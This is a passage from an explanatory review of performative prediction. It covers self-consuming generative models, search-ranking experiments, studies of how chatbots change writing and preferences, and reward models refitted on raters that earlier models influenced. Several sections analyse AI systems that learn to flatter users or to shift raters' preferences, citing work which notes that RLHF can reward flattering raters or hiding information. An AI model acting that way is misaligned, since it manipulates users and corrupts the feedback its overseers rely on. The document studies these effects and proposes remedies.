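Their theory assumes that the user sees K pictures from the current model and picks picture k with probability

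exp(r(x_k)) / (exp(r(x₁)) + … + exp(r(x_K))),

which is the Bradley-Terry model extended to K options. The next model trains only on the picks. The scores r represent the users' preferences and stay the same in every round.

Suppose 10 per cent of the pictures are watercolours, and users score them one point higher than the rest. With two pictures per prompt, 14 per cent of the picks are watercolours. With a very large number of pictures per prompt, the share is 23 per cent. If each new model reproduces the previous round's picks and users again choose from a very large number of pictures, watercolours make up 94 per cent of the picks after five rounds.

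Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of exp(r) rises every round by at least an amount proportional to the variance of exp(r), until almost all pictures have the highest score that the first model could produce. When K is very large, t rounds of picking have the same effect as one round of RLHF with κ = 1/t. The effect accumulates in the same way when each round of RLHF starts from the previous round's policy.

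Mixing in reference data limits the drift. If a fraction q of each training set consists of users' picks and the rest comes from the reference distribution, Ferbach and colleagues' bound on the KL divergence from that distribution becomes

KL ≤ log((1 − q)/(1 − qK)),

provided that q is below 1/K. With four pictures per prompt and 10 per cent picks, the divergence never exceeds 0.41, however many rounds take place. The average of exp(r) still stays above its initial value. Unlike in Hardt's example of language models trained partly on their own output, the reference distribution is not a stable point here, because users' picks always favour the higher scores.

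An experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, tested the theory with an image classifier in place of users. In each of ten rounds, the generative model produced 50,000 pictures and was trained on 2,500 selected using the classifier's score. When the score was the classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the model came to produce almost only aeroplanes.

In another run, the score was the classifier's confidence in its most likely class. This score is not defined in terms of any particular class, but the classifier is more confident about some classes than others, and the classes became increasingly unequal. Adding reference data, so that picks made up a third of the training set, kept the classes roughly equal while the average score still rose. A third exceeds the bound for any K above two, so the experiment suggests that the bound is stricter than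 necessary.

According to this result, the model comes to match the preferences of the people who choose among its outputs, who may not be typical of its users. Ferbach and colleagues cite the documentation of one set of image ratings, which warns that the raters were mostly from Western, educated and rich countries. Some of the people choosing may also be hostile. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with malicious choices, and its results suggest that a limited amount of real data does not protect the model from such choices.

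## Evidence that deployed models change behaviour and preferences

The theory matters in practice only if real distribution maps vary, meaning that people would have produced different data under a different model. Tracking the data over time cannot settle this, because people also change for reasons other than the model, and even data that depend on the model stop changing once the population has settled at a stable model.

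### Performative power

The formal definition of performative power, which limits what a firm can gain by steering people, comes from Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) in *Performative Power*. Let z(u) be the data that person u produces under the firm's current algorithm, and z_f(u) the data that the same person would produce if the firm switched to algorithm f. The firm's performative power is

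P = max over f in F of the average over all u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where F is the set of algorithms the firm could switch to, and dist is a measure of the distance between two data points.

Suppose z(u) is the number of minutes a day that viewer u spends on prank videos. If ranking pranks higher would add six minutes for half the viewers and change nothing for the rest, the average change is three minutes. P is then at least 3, and it is higher if some other change to the ranking would change viewing time more, so any single experiment gives a lower bound. The investigator does not need to know why viewers respond or which rivals the platform competes with, which makes the measure attractive in competition cases, where a platform's market is hard to define.

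In a simple model of people who adjust their features to get a better decision, Hardt and colleagues show that a monopolist has the most power and that tailoring decisions to individuals increases it. Two firms offering interchangeable services have none. For real platforms, they propose measuring how much an item's display position affects users' behaviour, because a platform that controls the position has at least that much power.

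### Rearranging search results

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company 2.42 billion euros for favouring its own shopping comparison service. Google had moved rival services down its search results and shown its own in prominent boxes. For *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) built a browser extension that rearranges a page of search results before the user sees it, to measure how many clicks such changes can redirect.

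The researchers recruited 85 people personally or by email, who searched as usual between September 2023 and January 2024. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide the shopping boxes, sometimes along with the advertisements. One arrangement combined hiding and swapping. The researchers discarded each person's first four days, when participants might still have been aware of being in a study, which left 45,625 clicks, nearly 99 per cent of them on Google.

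Google's top result received 43 per cent of clicks in its usual place and 24 per cent one place lower, a loss of about 44 per cent of its clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 percentage points, or more than half. Combined changes caused larger losses. On searches where Google would normally show a shopping box, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks when it was moved down one place and the box and advertisements were added.

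The two-place drop implies that Google's performative power over clicks on the top result is at least 0.27 clicks per search. The true figure could be higher even for this one change, because some users may have clicked the result only when it was lower on the page. Those extra clicks offset lost clicks in the average, but performative power counts both as changes.

In every arrangement, whichever result came first received the most clicks. A search engine that learned from clicks would therefore find support for any of these rankings, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe them all as close to performatively stable. Clicks also depended on the result itself, since Google's top choice received more clicks in first place than either of the other two results did there.

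This experiment changed people's choices within a single search. The analysis assumes that rearranging one search does not affect how people behave in the next, so it cannot detect a lasting change in habits or tastes. The participants were also not a representative sample of the public, although the Commission had reported a similar loss from a two-place drop in the United Kingdom.

### What one model's logs leave open

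A platform usually cannot get this evidence from its ordinary records. Suppose a model always predicts 10 minutes for a certain video, and people watch it for 10 minutes on average. These records come from only one deployed model, so, as with the biased coin, they are consistent with several strengths of feedback, including none and b = 0.9.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that the problem generally remains even with records of many different items, if the deployed model is a deterministic function of the features. They consider cases where each prediction affects only its own outcome, not the features. If the platform has recorded its predictions, they identify three kinds of variation that can reveal the predictions' effect in these cases.

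The simplest way to measure the effect of predictions is to vary them at random. If the platform raises or lowers its prediction by a minute by coin toss, feedback of 0.9 produces average watch times of 10.9 and 9.1 minutes, while no feedback produces 10 in both groups. Rounding can also work. If the platform rounds predictions to the nearest 5 minutes, videos with raw predictions of 7.4 and 7.6 get predictions of 5 and 10, although they are probably of almost the same quality. A jump in watch time between them therefore reveals the effect of the prediction. The third kind of variation occurs by accident when a model has many more parameters than it needs. Its predictions then contain irregularities that are absent from the relationship between features and quality, and outcomes follow those irregularities only if the predictions have an effect.

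Ignoring the effect makes forecasts worse whenever the model changes. With squared loss and linear feedback of coefficient b, a new model that perfectly fits the averages in the old data has an extra loss of b² times the average squared difference between its predictions and the old model's. If b = 0.9 and the predictions differ by 2 minutes, the extra loss is 3.24 squared minutes, equivalent to a typical error of 1.8 minutes.

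Researchers have used this approach to test Wisconsin's predictions of which pupils will not graduate. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that if the warnings worked, pupils with a high predicted risk should be less likely to drop out than otherwise similar pupils with a lower predicted risk.

A holdout group, which the model does not affect, gives a more direct comparison. If the group stays the same for long enough, the comparison can also capture slow responses and changes in people's features. But *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of performative prediction, notes that holdouts are difficult for hospital models that predict readmission or death, where a holdout might mean withholding a useful warning. A holdout also compares the deployed model with no model, whereas a developer choosing between two models needs to know how their effects differ.

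Deploying several models one after another does not solve the problem, because outside conditions can change between deployments. The two-round estimate of feedback has the same weakness. *HorizonBench* (2026) shows how much preferences can change without a model's influence. It followed 160 people for 13 weeks, who rated six preferences related to a planned life event before the event and two weeks after. After 17.5 per cent of the events, between two and five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

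Running the models at the same time on randomly chosen groups removes this problem, since life events affect every group alike. This method works less well when people influence one another. If a navigation service sends half of its drivers down a country road, the other half will find less traffic on the main road.

### A detector for performative drift

Companies often monitor their data for drift, but ordinary detectors do not show whether the deployed model caused it. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) proposes a detector that deliberately varies the predictions and checks whether the data change in response.

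In a loan example, the detector divides applicants into bands by a feature such as income, then approves alternate bands and rejects the others, whatever their actual risk. After a set number of applications, 1,000 by default, it swaps the decisions. If approving a loan encourages similar people to apply, the approved bands should grow before each swap and shrink after it. Drift from other causes is unlikely to follow this schedule. For each period, the detector compares the first and last 100 applications, and a statistical test checks whether the changes differ between approved and rejected bands.

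In simulations with 100,000 examples, the detector found strong feedback reliably and was more sensitive when the periods were longer. Sudden outside changes caused few problems unless they happened more often than the swaps. When there was no feedback, the detector raised false alarms in 0 to 20 per cent of runs. This rate is high for a test with a 1 per cent significance threshold, although Gower-Winter and colleagues call it low.

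A standard detector that monitors a model's errors missed the feedback in every simulation, because self-fulfilling predictions need not increase the error and can reduce it. Another standard detector, which monitors the features, often found the drift but could not identify its source.

No dataset with known performative drift was available, so the researchers added simulated feedback to three real datasets. Their detector worked well on loan applications and water quality but failed on credit card fraud, where only 0.172 per cent of the transactions were fraudulent. Using it on real people would also require the lender to knowingly give some of them wrong predictions.

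The detector also became less sensitive when a fixed classifier handled a quarter or more of the cases. That classifier's feedback had already pushed the population towards a settled state, which left less movement to detect. A company is therefore more likely to find the effect if it tests early. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes testing even earlier, by randomizing interventions while a company is still collecting labels, before it trains a model.

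### Writing and stated opinions

Language models can affect what people write as well as what they click. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A random 55 could use GPT-4o mini as they liked, and the other 45 wrote without a language model. About half of the 55 relied on the model to generate much of their text. The share of neutral essays was 69 per cent higher among these heavy users than in the group without a model, and their essays contained about half as many pronouns.

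The study found changes in writing style and stated opinion within a single essay. Its questionnaires asked about AI and creativity, not money, so they do not show whether the writers' own views became more neutral. Random assignment determined only who could use the model, not how much they used it, and people without a firm opinion may have been more willing to let it write for them. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who did not would remove this bias, but would probably give a smaller effect, since the lighter users wrote much as the control group did.

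Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as the control group was. A developer who collected only satisfaction ratings would have missed the change.

A second test avoided self-selection. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, and had three language models revise them using the expert feedback the students had received. The students' own revisions changed the frequency of most parts of speech by less than 5 per cent. The models' general revisions cut pronouns by 40 to 60 per cent, and some edits changed an essay's conclusion even when the models were told only to correct grammar. The test did not measure the effect on writers, who could reject the edits. But if writers accept them, later language models will train on essays that carry a person's name and are no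 longer reference data.

The same paper examines reviews of research papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. A detection tool classified 21 per cent of the reviews as generated by a language model, and these gave scores a point higher on average. The most likely explanation is that the model made the judgement for the reviewer rather than changing the reviewer's standards. Raters who let a chatbot choose between two responses would similarly replace their own judgements with the chatbot's in a reward model's training data.

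### Preferences after repeated conversations

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026, *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*) studied whether talking to an AI changes whom people want to talk to next. In two experiments, participants chose whether to share an emotional experience with a person or an AI. They were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their choice. The analysis covered 944 people, 529 of whom talked to GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.6.

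Talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one in the future, including those who had asked for a person. Random assignment makes this good evidence of an effect, though the study measured what people said they would choose immediately after the conversation. Only participants who had originally chosen the AI rated its support above a person's.

Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a study of 981 people who talked to an AI for about five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants' preferences moved towards talking to AI about personal matters and away from talking to people, but only when the conversations turned personal. To the extent that participants chose how much to reveal, those who revealed more may have differed from the others in ways that also affected their preferences.

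What moved in these studies was again a choice, but one that could change which users supply a chatbot's feedback.

*Tailored to you* (2026), a study from Google DeepMind, had 992 people ask a language model for advice on each of five days. Some used an ordinary model, some a model that remembered earlier conversations, and some a model given information from a survey they had filled in. Several changes in how people interacted with the AI came mainly from repeated exposure rather than personalization, but people who used the personalized models differed in their attitudes and behaviour when seeking advice and sharing information.

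If using any of the three models changes people in the same way, D(θ) depends on whether a model is deployed but not on which of the three it is. Retraining from one to another would then cause no further shift, although people would still differ from how they were before the first deployment. Only the differences that came from personalization are evidence that the choice of model matters.

Some of the effects may reach beyond conversations with AI. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people through 12 sessions over three weeks. In a separate study, participants described a personal problem, had a short conversation with each of three models (one sycophantic, one neutral and one that challenged them), and said which they preferred. This measures their preference on one occasion. The test would have to be repeated after months with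 one of the models to show whether using it changes that preference.

### Judgements of which answer is better

The change that would matter most for iterated RLHF is a change in which responses people judge to be better. The closest evidence comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In 2023, 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. Two years later, 530 of them, from 52 countries, compared four models without knowing which was which.

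One model was an ordinary version of Llama, and another had a description of the participant in its prompt. The other two had been trained further on the 2023 ratings, one on everyone's ratings together and one that also accounted for each individual's ratings. Participants preferred these two. A complete change in taste would probably have removed this advantage, so the result suggests that some preferences lasted.

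It does not show that the participants' own tastes stayed the same. Accounting for individual ratings worked only slightly better than pooling everyone's, so much of what carried over may have been preferences that most people share. Training on the ratings also made the models wordier, more sycophantic and more inclined to build a relationship with the user, all traits that people tend to reward in short tests.

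The participants also judged different answers on the two occasions. In 2023 the models had instructions to keep their answers under 50 words, and the later answers came from different models. No one assigned participants to use particular assistants in the two years between the studies. Even a clear change in their ratings could therefore have come from the new answers, the assistants they had used or something unrelated to AI.

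Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o simulate each participant. The simulated participants ranked the four models in roughly the right order overall, but they predicted a person's judgements much less accurately than that person's own repeated judgements did. Simulations of preference drift that use language models in place of people may therefore miss how individuals respond.

None of these studies measures whether people's judgements of the same answers change across successive deployed models. A developer could test this by randomly assigning users to one of two models for several months, then asking both groups to judge the same pairs of answers, none written by either model. Repeating the test after each round of retraining would show whether the difference between the groups grew. If 60 per cent of one group and 63 per cent of the other preferred the more flattering answer, the test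 would need about 4,100 independent judgements per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level.

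## Reward models retrained on preferences that earlier models shaped

If people's judgements of the same answers change from one deployed model to the next, a reward model can match its raters exactly and still reflect preferences that earlier reward models helped to create.

### Accuracy and flattery

The recursion for clicks also applies to Bradley-Terry scores, because both work in log-odds. The following example is an illustration with invented numbers. A chatbot can answer a question accurately, flatter the user, or give a neutral reply. A reply with a high score appears more often, and people come to like what they are used to, so its appeal to raters is

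u + b·r,

where u is its appeal before any influence, r is its score in the deployed reward model, and b is the feedback strength. The log-odds of choosing one reply over another equal the difference in their appeal, so the neutral reply can have an appeal and a score of 0 throughout.

Suppose accuracy has u = 1 and b = 0.1, and flattery has u = 0.5 and b = 0.7. People initially prefer accuracy, but their taste for flattery grows much more. With enough comparisons, each refit sets a reply's score to its current appeal, so the next score is u + br, where r is the last score, as in Hardt's analysis of logistic models. The developer fits the first reward model before any influence, so the first score is r = u.

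| Reward model | Score for accuracy | Score for flattery | Raters choosing accuracy over flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any influence | 1.000 | 0.500 | 62% |
| After one retraining | 1.100 | 0.850 | 56% |
| After two | 1.110 | 1.095 | 50% |
| After three | 1.111 | 1.267 | 46% |
| Stable | 1.111 | 1.667 | 36% |

Flattery ranks first after the third retraining, and the scores settle at u/(1 − b), which is 1.11 for accuracy and 1.67 for flattery. With the same values of u, flattery would overtake accuracy at any feedback strength b between 0.55 and 1. The starting scores don't affect where the scores settle, because both values of b are below one.

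A developer who tested each reward model on held-out comparisons would see nothing wrong. The stable reward model predicts exactly how often raters choose each reply. If raters compare all three pairs equally often, the reply with the higher score wins 66 per cent of the test comparisons before any influence and 74 per cent at the stable point. Accuracy improves because raters agree more. The share who prefer flattery to the neutral reply rises from 62 per cent to 84 per cent.

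For simplicity, the example treats all raters as alike, gives the reward model unlimited data, and lets appeal rise linearly without a ceiling. If the influence levelled off early, flattery might never overtake accuracy. Users could also tire of flattery, which would make b negative. Users see only replies, not scores, and how often a policy gives a reply also depends on the scores of all the other replies and on the KL weight. The influence in the example depends only on the current model, so raters would return to their original preferences as soon as the developer withdrew it.

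### What a reward model gains by changing its raters

A stable reward model fits the preferences that its own deployment produced. A performatively optimal one would shift those preferences further, because a reward model's loss is lower when its raters are easier to predict. Suppose that raters compare each reply only with the neutral one, and that scores must lie between −5 and 5. The stable model scores flattery at 1.67, and its average loss on those comparisons is 0.44. The performatively optimal score is 5, which would raise the appeal of flattery to 4, so that 98 per cent of raters chose it over the neutral reply, and the loss would fall to 0.10.

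For accuracy, the optimal score is about 1.25, slightly above the stable score of 1.11, because the score barely changes raters' opinion of accuracy. The optimal reward model therefore inflates scores most where raters are easiest to influence.

The loss does not depend on what people end up liking. If the reward model scored flattery at −5, 95 per cent of raters would prefer the neutral reply, and the loss would be 0.24, still lower than at the stable model. Anyone choosing between deployed reward models by their loss would therefore pick either extreme over the stable model.

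### When preferences follow the model

The flattery example has one stable reward model, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that can have many. As in Ferbach and colleagues' set-up, users pick from each model's output and the next model trains on the picks, sometimes mixed with reference data. Here the users are simulated, and their reward for a sample measures how closely its features match their current preferences. A factor τ multiplies the reward and sets how strongly users favour samples with higher reward. After each round, the preferences move part of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

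The type of output that comes to dominate can depend on whether users' preferences change. Suppose a model produces 90 per cent airplanes and 10 per cent cats, and users slightly prefer cats, choosing them 55 per cent of the time when they see one of each. In each round, users pick from a very large number of pictures, and the model is retrained on their picks. If their preferences never change, cats outnumber airplanes after 11 rounds. If their preferences move halfway towards the model's output in each round, users already prefer airplanes after the first round, and airplanes come to dominate.

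Wei and colleagues prove that when the model trains only on the outputs users pick, every type of output can be an equilibrium, where the model produces only that type and users want only that type. Their theorem on how the system reaches such an equilibrium is narrower. For types with no features in common, it guarantees a takeover by one type, such as airplanes, only when that type already makes up more than seven eighths of the output and users' preferences are already close to it.

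The same lock-in occurred in experiments that began from a much more even start. An image generator produced 10,000 pictures a round in the ten classes of CIFAR-10, and a simulated user with τ = 5 selected 5,000 for training. When the user initially preferred airplanes, their share of the output rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats moved the output towards cats. GPT-2, a small language model, was trained on news articles in the same way. When the simulated user preferred sports, more than 90 per cent of its output was about sports within ten rounds.

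The main experiment barely tests the effect of changing preferences, and fixed preferences would probably have given much the same results. The preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output each round, so after 20 rounds at least 82 per cent of the weight was still on the original preference, which already favoured the class that won. Wei and colleagues attribute the differences between runs to the share of reference data, not to movement in the preferences. When they let preferences move 30 per cent of the way per round, lock-in was slower, because the mixed output of the early rounds diluted the user's liking for airplanes.

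### How much reference data is enough?

Reference data can remove the dependence on the starting point. Let q be the share of each training set that consists of users' picks. Wei and colleagues prove that the model and the preferences converge to a single equilibrium from any start if

q · [2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) + 4τe^(4τ)] < 1.

The proof is a contraction argument like the one for repeated risk minimization, with the distance between preferences added to the distance between models. At τ = 5, the expression in brackets is about 10.7 billion, so the theorem requires q to be below about one in ten billion. The experiment used a q of 10 per cent, so the theorem does not explain why the output stayed close to an even mix of classes whether the simulated user started out preferring airplanes or cats.

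The condition requires q to be below one sixth even at τ = 0, where any q below one makes differences shrink. At that value users pick at random, so their picks reproduce the current model's output.

A simpler argument explains the experiment. When 90 per cent of the training data is spread evenly over ten classes, each class makes up between 9 and 19 per cent of the data, whatever users pick. A model that reproduces its training data must stay within those limits. With q at one half, the upper limit is 55 per cent, and airplanes settled at around 50 per cent.

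This argument applies to the output but not to the users. By the paper's update rule, one simulated user still strongly preferred airplanes after 20 rounds and the other still strongly preferred cats. The two runs had nearly the same output but had not yet reached the same equilibrium.

Wei and colleagues also ask which reference data a developer should buy. Their test requires frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to make up at least 8 per cent of the output. The invented cost of a real picture ranges from 1 for an airplane or automobile to 30 for a frog. They assume the worst case, in which users never pick any of the four protected classes, so reference data must supply the whole 8 per cent for each. For a training set of 5,000 pictures, that means buying 400 of each protected class at a total cost of 44,000, and the cheapest plan includes almost no other reference pictures.

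| Reference data | Picks in the training set | Cost per round | Smallest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even mix of classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Even mix of classes | 20% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Designed mix | 67% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The designed mix met the target for a third less than the even mix that also met it. But the designed mix contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs, so those classes depended entirely on users' picks.

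The same approach worked less well for text. Wei and colleagues wanted world news to make up at least 15 per cent of GPT-2's output. GPT-2 does not reproduce its training mixture faithfully, and with evenly mixed data it produced only about 37.5 per cent as much world news as the theory predicted. They therefore raised the target in the calculation to 40 per cent. The designed data cost 26,250 a round, compared with 10,938 and 19,688 for two even mixes. World news still reached only 14 per cent of the output, compared with 12 per cent for the even mixes.

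The method protects only what the designer decides to protect. Wei and colleagues warn that someone could use it to filter out particular content.

### Whose preferences should count?

If raters preferred accuracy before the chatbot was deployed and flattery afterward, collecting more data from either period will not settle which preferences the reward model should learn. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give a similar example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Alice asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. When she later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food, the assistant has to follow either her earlier request or her later one.

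"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" extends the Markov decision process so that the reward depends on a person's "cognitive state", including their preferences, beliefs and emotions, which the system's actions can change. It calls a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best according to every state the person could reach. In one example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but after he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates each further exposure at +100. Adding up Bob's ratings as he gives them makes exposure worthwhile from the third step onwards. Including his cognitive state in the problem makes his changes predictable but does not determine which ratings should count.

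Carroll and colleagues compare eight criteria. The table applies each one to the flattery example, which is not in their paper. It treats a reply's appeal as a measure of how well the reply serves people, and the neutral reply as equivalent to having no system.

| Criterion | Preferences that count | Choice in the flattery example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's preferences at each moment | Flattery, if the horizon is at least six rounds | Can reward changing people |
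| Final reward | Those the person ends up with, applied to everything before | Flattery, given enough rounds | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | Those the person started with | Accuracy | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Accuracy, if raters would not have changed anyway | Gives up improvements on that course |
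| Constrained real-time reward | Current ones, with no influence allowed | The neutral reply | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | Current ones, for the next step only | Accuracy at first, flattery once raters have changed | Can still reward quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that someone has judged correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose it |
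| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Accuracy or flattery | Often permits only inaction |

The six-round horizon comes from comparing total appeal. Over the first six rounds, the total is 6.57 for always flattering and 6.54 for always answering accurately, and flattery's lead then grows. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this result for a person who can change only once and cannot change back. If the changed person's ratings can average higher than the original person's ever could, a system that maximizes real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change the person.

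Comparisons don't provide enough information for such sums, because they determine Bradley-Terry scores only up to an added constant. If flattery made people enjoy every reply less, including the neutral one, the comparisons could stay the same. A developer who sets the neutral reply's score to 0 for both the original and the changed raters assumes that both groups value that reply equally.

#### Earlier preferences

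Carroll and colleagues show that optimizing for people's original preferences can still reward changing people. In their example, Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, and the best policy by his initial preferences keeps him one. If he stops being one by chance, the policy changes him back.

The criterion can also push people away from where they started. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man wants above all to be a poet. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would hate the life. Judged by his original ambition, the assistant should urge him on and keep him at it, however unhappy he becomes.

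Periodically refitting the reward model does not necessarily solve this, as Carroll and colleagues point out, because a person whose preferences a model has changed may ask for more of the same. In the flattery example, the stable reward model learns from current raters, 64 per cent of whom now prefer flattery to accuracy, and each refit returns the same scores.

#### Later preferences

The argument for using later preferences is that people often judge better in hindsight. Carroll and colleagues object that this gives a system "carte blanche" to influence people, since the people it has influenced are the ones who judge it. They consider ordinary RLHF similar to the final-reward criterion, because raters judge a response after reading it. On this account, a model can improve its ratings by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They also list RLHF under myopic reward,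 because its reward does not count what happens in later conversations. A chatbot could therefore learn to win over a rater within one response without having any incentive to change that rater's tastes for the next round. Repeated retraining can change those tastes anyway, as the flattery example shows, because each refit is trained on whatever preferences the raters have by then.

#### Preferences people would endorse on reflection

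A third option is to use the preferences people would endorse if they were better informed and had thought more carefully, rather than their earlier or later ones. Carroll and colleagues classify this as privileged reward. They cite Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to build AI around what humanity would want under such conditions, as well as work that corrects for people's cognitive biases.

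Training on the preferences people would hold on reflection is appealing because most people would probably not want to be talked into preferring flattery. But nobody can collect comparisons from people's idealized selves, so a developer would have to model them, and that model would include the developer's own view of good reflection. Even a system trained on the right preferences can lead people away from them, as in the poet's case, where satisfying the chosen preferences changes the person who holds them.

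#### Requiring every version to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which avoids the choice. A policy is unambiguously desirable if it is at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could come to have. ParetoUD picks one of these policies such that any other policy that is better by some sets of preferences is worse by others. This excludes exposing Bob to conspiracy theories, because that is worse than inaction by his original preferences.

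ParetoUD allows flattery in the example. Both the original and the changed raters prefer a flattering reply to a neutral one, so flattery is unambiguously desirable. The original raters prefer an accurate reply to a flattering one and the changed raters prefer the reverse, so neither reply is better for everyone and the criterion allows both. In other cases ParetoUD is too strict, because at least one version of the person objects to each action. Carroll and colleagues conclude that any criterion either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that it often recommends doing nothing. They assume that the designer knows everyone's preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not remove the problem.

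### Remedies for reward models

A developer's remedies correspond roughly to these criteria. Comparisons collected before the first deployment represent people's initial preferences. New comparisons from people who have not used the model represent the preferences people would have had without it. Either kind can serve as reference data when the developer refits the reward model.

In the flattery example, suppose raters compare each reply only with the neutral one, and half of the comparisons come from unexposed people, who have the original preferences. The stable scores are then 1.05 for accuracy and 0.75 for flattery. Accuracy stays ahead as long as the unexposed group supplies slightly more than a fifth of the comparisons. Unlike the reference pictures in the experiments by Wei and colleagues, these comparisons do not directly limit what the chatbot produces. The exposed raters also still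 like flattery more than they did before.

Comparing long-term users with unexposed raters could also reveal the change. In this example, 62 per cent of unexposed raters would choose accuracy over flattery, compared with 36 per cent of long-term users. About 55 judgements from each group could detect a difference that large, compared with 4,100 for a difference of three percentage points.

Raters who have never used a chatbot may be hard to recruit. Their number is falling, and they probably differ from users in other ways. A developer could create a comparable group by randomly assigning some users to a frozen older model, but that model could still influence their preferences. These users would also miss later improvements. Using old comparisons avoids the recruitment problem, but they become outdated as tastes change for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

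Penalizing induced change requires the same information. Suppose the developer estimates how far a reply's appeal has risen above u and subtracts a fraction c of that rise from its score. With c = 1, the scores return to the original preferences. In the example, a c above 0.23 is enough to keep accuracy first, because lowering flattery's score also weakens the influence that raises its appeal. The result is close to that of the unexposed raters, since both methods count only part of the change.

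A developer might use Hardt's two-round method to estimate u from its own records, without unexposed raters. Flattery's score rises by 0.35 and then by 0.245, so b = 0.245 / 0.35 = 0.7 and u = 0.85 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5. But with 1,000 comparisons against the neutral reply, each score has a standard error of about 0.07, which is much larger than accuracy's second change of 0.01.

The penalty that divides every refitted score by 1 + δ requires no estimate of u, and in this example it keeps accuracy ranked first when δ is above 0.3. But a developer who doesn't know b can't tell how large δ needs to be.

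### When a change in preferences is learning

All of these remedies treat induced change as an error, but some induced change is not one. Suppose the reply with u = 0.5 and b = 0.7 cites its sources instead of flattering. People might find the citations tedious at first and come to value them after catching a few mistakes. The scores would follow the same path as they did for flattery, and every remedy that keeps flattery below the plain accurate reply would also keep the sourced reply below it. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own examples, where changing the story but not the mathematics can make an objectionable influence look desirable.

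Some products are meant to influence their users. Carroll and colleagues mention educational assistants and therapy chatbots, and their example of a man called Charlie shows the harm that ruling out influence can do. Charlie endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when a therapy chatbot learns his preferences, so a chatbot that maximizes those preferences would encourage the patterns, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, a reward model trained only on people who have never used the chatbot might undervalue skills that users learn from it.

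Evidence other than people's preferences can separate some of these cases. If the sourced replies lead users to make fewer factual errors, that justifies the change in taste without asking the changed users. Flattery would be unlikely to pass this test. Factual checks also help when a model has changed users' beliefs. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) describes a loop in which language models learn people's beliefs, reinforce them in conversation and then learn from the result, and it predicts that the loop can entrench false beliefs. Raters who had picked up a false belief from a chatbot would mark a correct answer as wrong, and a reward model fitted to their judgements would tend to give that answer a low score. For questions with a checkable answer, the developer can score the reply against the answer instead.

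No such test exists for tone, style or how much a chatbot should disagree with its user, so the developer has to decide which changes to allow, and it has a commercial interest in allowing those that keep people coming back. A developer could ask people before they start using a chatbot which changes in their own tastes they would welcome, and ask them again afterwards. Carroll and colleagues similarly propose letting people rate a change in their preferences directly, though their own formalism does not allow this. If people approve of a change both times, as they might with the sourced replies, counting the new preference is easy to defend. With flattery, people would probably reject the change beforehand and might not mind it afterwards, and the developer would still have to choose which answer to follow.
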